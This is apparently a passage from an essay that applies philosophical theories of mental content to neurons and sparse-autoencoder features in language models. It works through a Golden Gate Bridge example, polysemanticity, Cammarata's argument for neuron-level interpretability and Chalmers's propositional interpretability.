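A text that triggers the unit has less than a 1 percent chance of being about the bridge. Under Usher's trigger condition, the unit is still about the bridge as long as no other subject triggers it 90 percent of the time. His indicator condition, which requires the unit to be the best sign of its referent, is much harder to meet in a model with hundreds of thousands of units. Suppose a second unit fires on 80 percent of bridge texts and only 0.01 percent of others. A text that triggers this second unit has about a 7 percent chance of being about the bridge, so the first unit fails the indicator condition even though it fires on more bridge texts.

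Under Eliasmith's hypothesis, what a unit is about can depend on how we measure dependence. The unit's firing makes a bridge text 892 times as probable. By that ratio, which he uses in his proof about cats, the unit is about the bridge, and more than 99 percent of its firings are errors. Average mutual information can favor a broader subject. Suppose 40,000 of the other firings come from 100,000 texts about other famous landmarks. The unit then shares 0.0032 bits with "landmark or not" and only 0.00008 bits with "Golden Gate Bridge or not", so it would count as a landmark unit.

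So far the unit has either fired or not, but real units respond by degrees. This table divides the same firings into strong and weak ones:

| Response | Texts about the bridge | Other texts | Probability that the text is about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 700 | 100 | 87.5% |
| Weak | 200 | 99,899 | 0.2% |
| None | 100 | 99,899,001 | 0.0001% |

A researcher who reads only the strongest examples will find the bridge in seven out of eight and label the unit accordingly, even though the bridge hardly ever appears in a random sample of all the firings. Descriptions based on either sample are correct. Eliasmith's theory has an advantage here because it assigns content to the whole profile of responses and would use the strength of a response to estimate what the text is about.

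Applying Usher's theory requires deciding what counts as a state. Weak firing is triggered by 20 percent of bridge texts and nearly 40 percent of texts about other landmarks. If weak firing is a state of its own, it would be about other landmarks, and strong firing would be about the bridge.

Researchers were already checking weak responses in 2020. *Curve Detectors* examined neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that fire at curved lines, and sorted images by how strongly they activated these neurons. Images that activated them weakly contained things like edges and angles. The paper treats these weak responses as a natural extension of how the network detects curves, and concludes that any second function would have to be rare.

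The choice of test texts also matters. If a test used equal numbers of bridge texts and other texts, 99.9 percent of the bridge unit's firings would be on bridge texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the issue of which prompts researchers use, and points out that people interpret models partly to predict what they will do in untested situations. Eliasmith's "all stimulus conditions" would presumably have to include those situations. Researchers can at least estimate what a fly normally sees, but people keep finding new things to type into a language model.

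### From neurons to features

A neuron in a language model is usually a unit in one of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Its activity at each token is a single number. The model multiplies that number by a list of numbers learned for that neuron during training, then adds the result to a running internal state that later layers take as input.

Many neurons fire on seemingly unrelated passages, and researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so neuron 1 has no good label by itself.

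If this is right, researchers should label combinations. A *feature* is a direction in the model's activity that they treat as one unit. In a layer of three neurons, the direction (1, 1, 0) stands for equal activity in neurons 1 and 2 and none in neuron 3. *Sparse dictionary learning* looks for a large set of directions such that adding up just a few of them reproduces the layer's activity on any given token:

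x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here *x* is the list of the neurons' activities, *b* is a constant list, each *d* is a direction, and each *f* (zero or a positive number) is how active that feature is. A small network called a *sparse autoencoder* learns the directions by minimizing:

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error favors accuracy, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a rougher reconstruction.

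Anthropic (2023) made this method prominent with *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a small one-layer model. Its researchers broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which units were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. The following year, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude. When researchers boosted it, Claude brought up the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025).

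The boosting experiment is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but nothing in the formula refers to bridges or anything else outside the model. The autoencoder is trained to find directions that summarize the model's activity compactly, so a feature's label needs the same tests as a neuron's, and many labels did badly. Researchers who examined features more closely found that one labeled "God" might also fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also got different sets of features from the same model, which makes it harder to claim that these are the units in which the model represents things.

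### The case for single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. He had helped build the case against neurons and had started OpenAI's project on automatic explanations.

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that the neuron also fires at V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activity.

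Here the disjunction problem has a solution that researchers can test. Unlike "cat or car", the label "V shape" gives them reason to expect a response to flames, so it does more than describe the same pictures more neatly. It moves the referent closer to the input, much as "bee-looking thing" did for the predator, but here the evidence supports the move.

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. Many of its neurons can have negative as well as positive activity, so he counts each direction, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam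 engines.

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs only because the observer has missed a connection. *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired on words with "pr", on strings of apparently random characters, and on some Bengali. The strings turned out to be encoded "pr" words, and translating the Bengali revealed a connection to "pr" too.

Other neurons respond to things that are related only through the neuron's history. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization* and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. Recursive generalization explains why the neuron responds to all three, but not which of them it is about. Ryder would probably call its content equivocal.

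Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The earlier figure for that model was 1.7 percent. Better tools explain some of the difference, but the standard also changed. An explanation can correctly name a neuron's main subject and still predict less than half of the variance in its activity.

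Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. The objection is serious because a clever enough interpreter can find something in common between almost any two things. The best safeguard is to test whether the label correctly predicts cases the interpreter hasn't seen.

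Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this for neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote the labels, and the researchers tested them in three ways:

- **Prediction:** A judge model used the label to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison was with random text.
- **Simulation:** The researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activity with what the label predicted. This recovered 73 percent of the damage that was possible to repair.
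- **Writing:** A model used the label to write new text, which made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A judge with 95 percent accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it picks out in ordinary text, for the same reason as in the bridge example. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both for those passages and for the rest. The neuron would then fire strongly in only about one in 50 of the passages the judge picked out. The simulation is more informative because it tests whether the label describes the neuron's role in the model.

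Tigges and colleagues also found a reason to give strong firing more weight. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step, the model's average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9 percent. If the bridge unit is typical, most of its 99,899 weak firings on other texts make little difference to the model. That would justify ignoring most of them when we assign content, although the justification depends on how the model uses the firings, not on how often the unit fires. The average could also hide a large effect on a few unusual texts.

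Even so, they found that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which means they have more than one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing a single description on such a neuron produces a vague label that misses its specific patterns.

### The "John" neuron

The work so far mostly labels a neuron by what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. They tested the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

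One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to respond to a mixture of unrelated topics, and an automated description of what activates it didn't mention the name.

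Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The meaning of a neuron's output also stayed roughly the same across most of the model's layers. Their 1 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, since a neuron with varied triggers can still contribute a single concept each time it fires.

Eliasmith's theory can accommodate the "John" neuron because he allows a state's referent to be one of its effects, as eye position is for the cells that control the eye. Here the effect is a word, so the neuron seems to be about the name "John" rather than an evangelist or a piece of software. At least some of a model's vehicles are therefore probably about text, even if others are about the world.

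### Why the choice of vehicle matters

We can use a statistical theory to work out what a vehicle is about only after we have chosen the vehicle. In the example with three neurons for "cat", "chair" and "bread", we assume that the three things are equally common. Cats and chairs trigger neuron 1 equally reliably, so by Usher's trigger condition it represents neither. Neurons 1 and 2 fire together only for cats. The pair carries 0.92 bits of information about whether a cat is present, while neuron 1 alone carries 0.25. The same activity is therefore about cats if we choose the pair as the vehicle, but about nothing if we choose neuron 1 alone.

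We can't choose the vehicle by looking for the strongest dependence, because adding neurons never reduces the information a vehicle carries. The whole layer always carries at least as much as any neuron or feature in it. The indicator condition has a similar problem. By the same averaging argument we used for mammals and patterns of light, some complete pattern of activity that includes neuron 1's firing must be at least as good a sign of a cat as that firing alone. If complete patterns count as states, no single neuron can meet the condition.

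Researchers therefore need another reason to prefer one vehicle. Cammarata prefers neurons because they are the network's own parts, whereas features come from an autoencoder, a separate model trained to describe the network. Researchers once needed fewer features than neurons to explain a computation, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they can do it with just as few neurons. Neurons are also useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The selected neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

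These results support treating neurons as vehicles, but not as the only ones. Boosting the bridge feature changed Claude's answers, so combinations of neurons also have effects. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. In a more fanciful example from Nanda, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labeling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan.

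### What counts as representing

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "represent". *Use and usability* separates four things researchers may mean by it: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, a rat's brain might carry detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls in a usable format. That information is useless if the rat wants the cheese, but useful if it wants to climb out.

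The paper sorts ways of talking about representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Computer scientists often call activity inside a network a "representation" of its input in this sense, without implying that anything uses it. At Level 2, the information must be useful or in a usable format, and at Level 3, the system must use it.

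Neuroscientists often collect evidence at Level 1 but imply that other parts of the brain use the information. Many philosophers require more than information. *Use and usability* doesn't rank the levels, because each suits different research.

A label for a unit in a language model can likewise be a weak claim or a strong one. If a unit is labeled "bridge", the passages that activate it support the label at Level 1. Being able to recover the subject from the model's activity with a simple weighted sum is evidence at Level 2. Changing the unit's activity and checking whether the model's answer changes tests Level 3. But at Level 1, a state can have several contents at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture.

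### From a bridge to a belief about a bridge

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that even if every label were correct, we still wouldn't know what the system believes or wants. Labels like "bridge" give us concepts, but a belief is an attitude to a *proposition*, something that can be true or false, such as that the bridge is large. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

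We also need to know a system's attitude toward the proposition it represents. A system might represent that an earthquake has destroyed a city because it believes this has happened, is supposing so for the sake of argument, or has this as a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time.

Chalmers compares the task to the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 problem of working out, from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, what Karl believes, desires and means. Researchers can collect far more of those facts about a language model than about any person, so the main thing missing is a rule for inferring attitudes from the facts. Chalmers considers *psychosemantics*, the study of what gives mental states their content, as one source of such rules. Its main ingredients, which recur in theories from Dretske's onward, are the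 information a state carries and the use a system makes of it.

Chalmers's example of a thermostat shows why information isn't enough to tell a system's models from its goals. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. He calls these *generalized propositional attitudes*, so that we can talk about a system's models and goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. In a well-heated house, the room is nearly always close to the temperature on the dial, so the setting and the thermometer reading may carry almost the same information about the room. We can tell them apart by changing the room or the dial. If someone opens a window, the reading falls and the setting doesn't. If someone turns up the dial, the heating warms the room until the reading matches. The reading works as a model because it tracks the room's temperature, while the setting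 works as a goal because the system heats the room to reach it.

A bridge feature could take part in either kind of state. To find out which, researchers would need to look beyond the texts that activate it and check whether, given contrary evidence, the model gives up the state or acts to make the world match it.

Beliefs that aren't currently active are harder still for a statistical theory. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, such standing beliefs would be in the weights, the strengths of the connections between units. But a trained model's weights stay the same whatever text it receives, so they share zero bits of information with any stimulus. To find out what the weights depend on, a researcher would have to vary the training instead, for example by training one copy of the model on texts in which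 France has moved its capital to Lyon.
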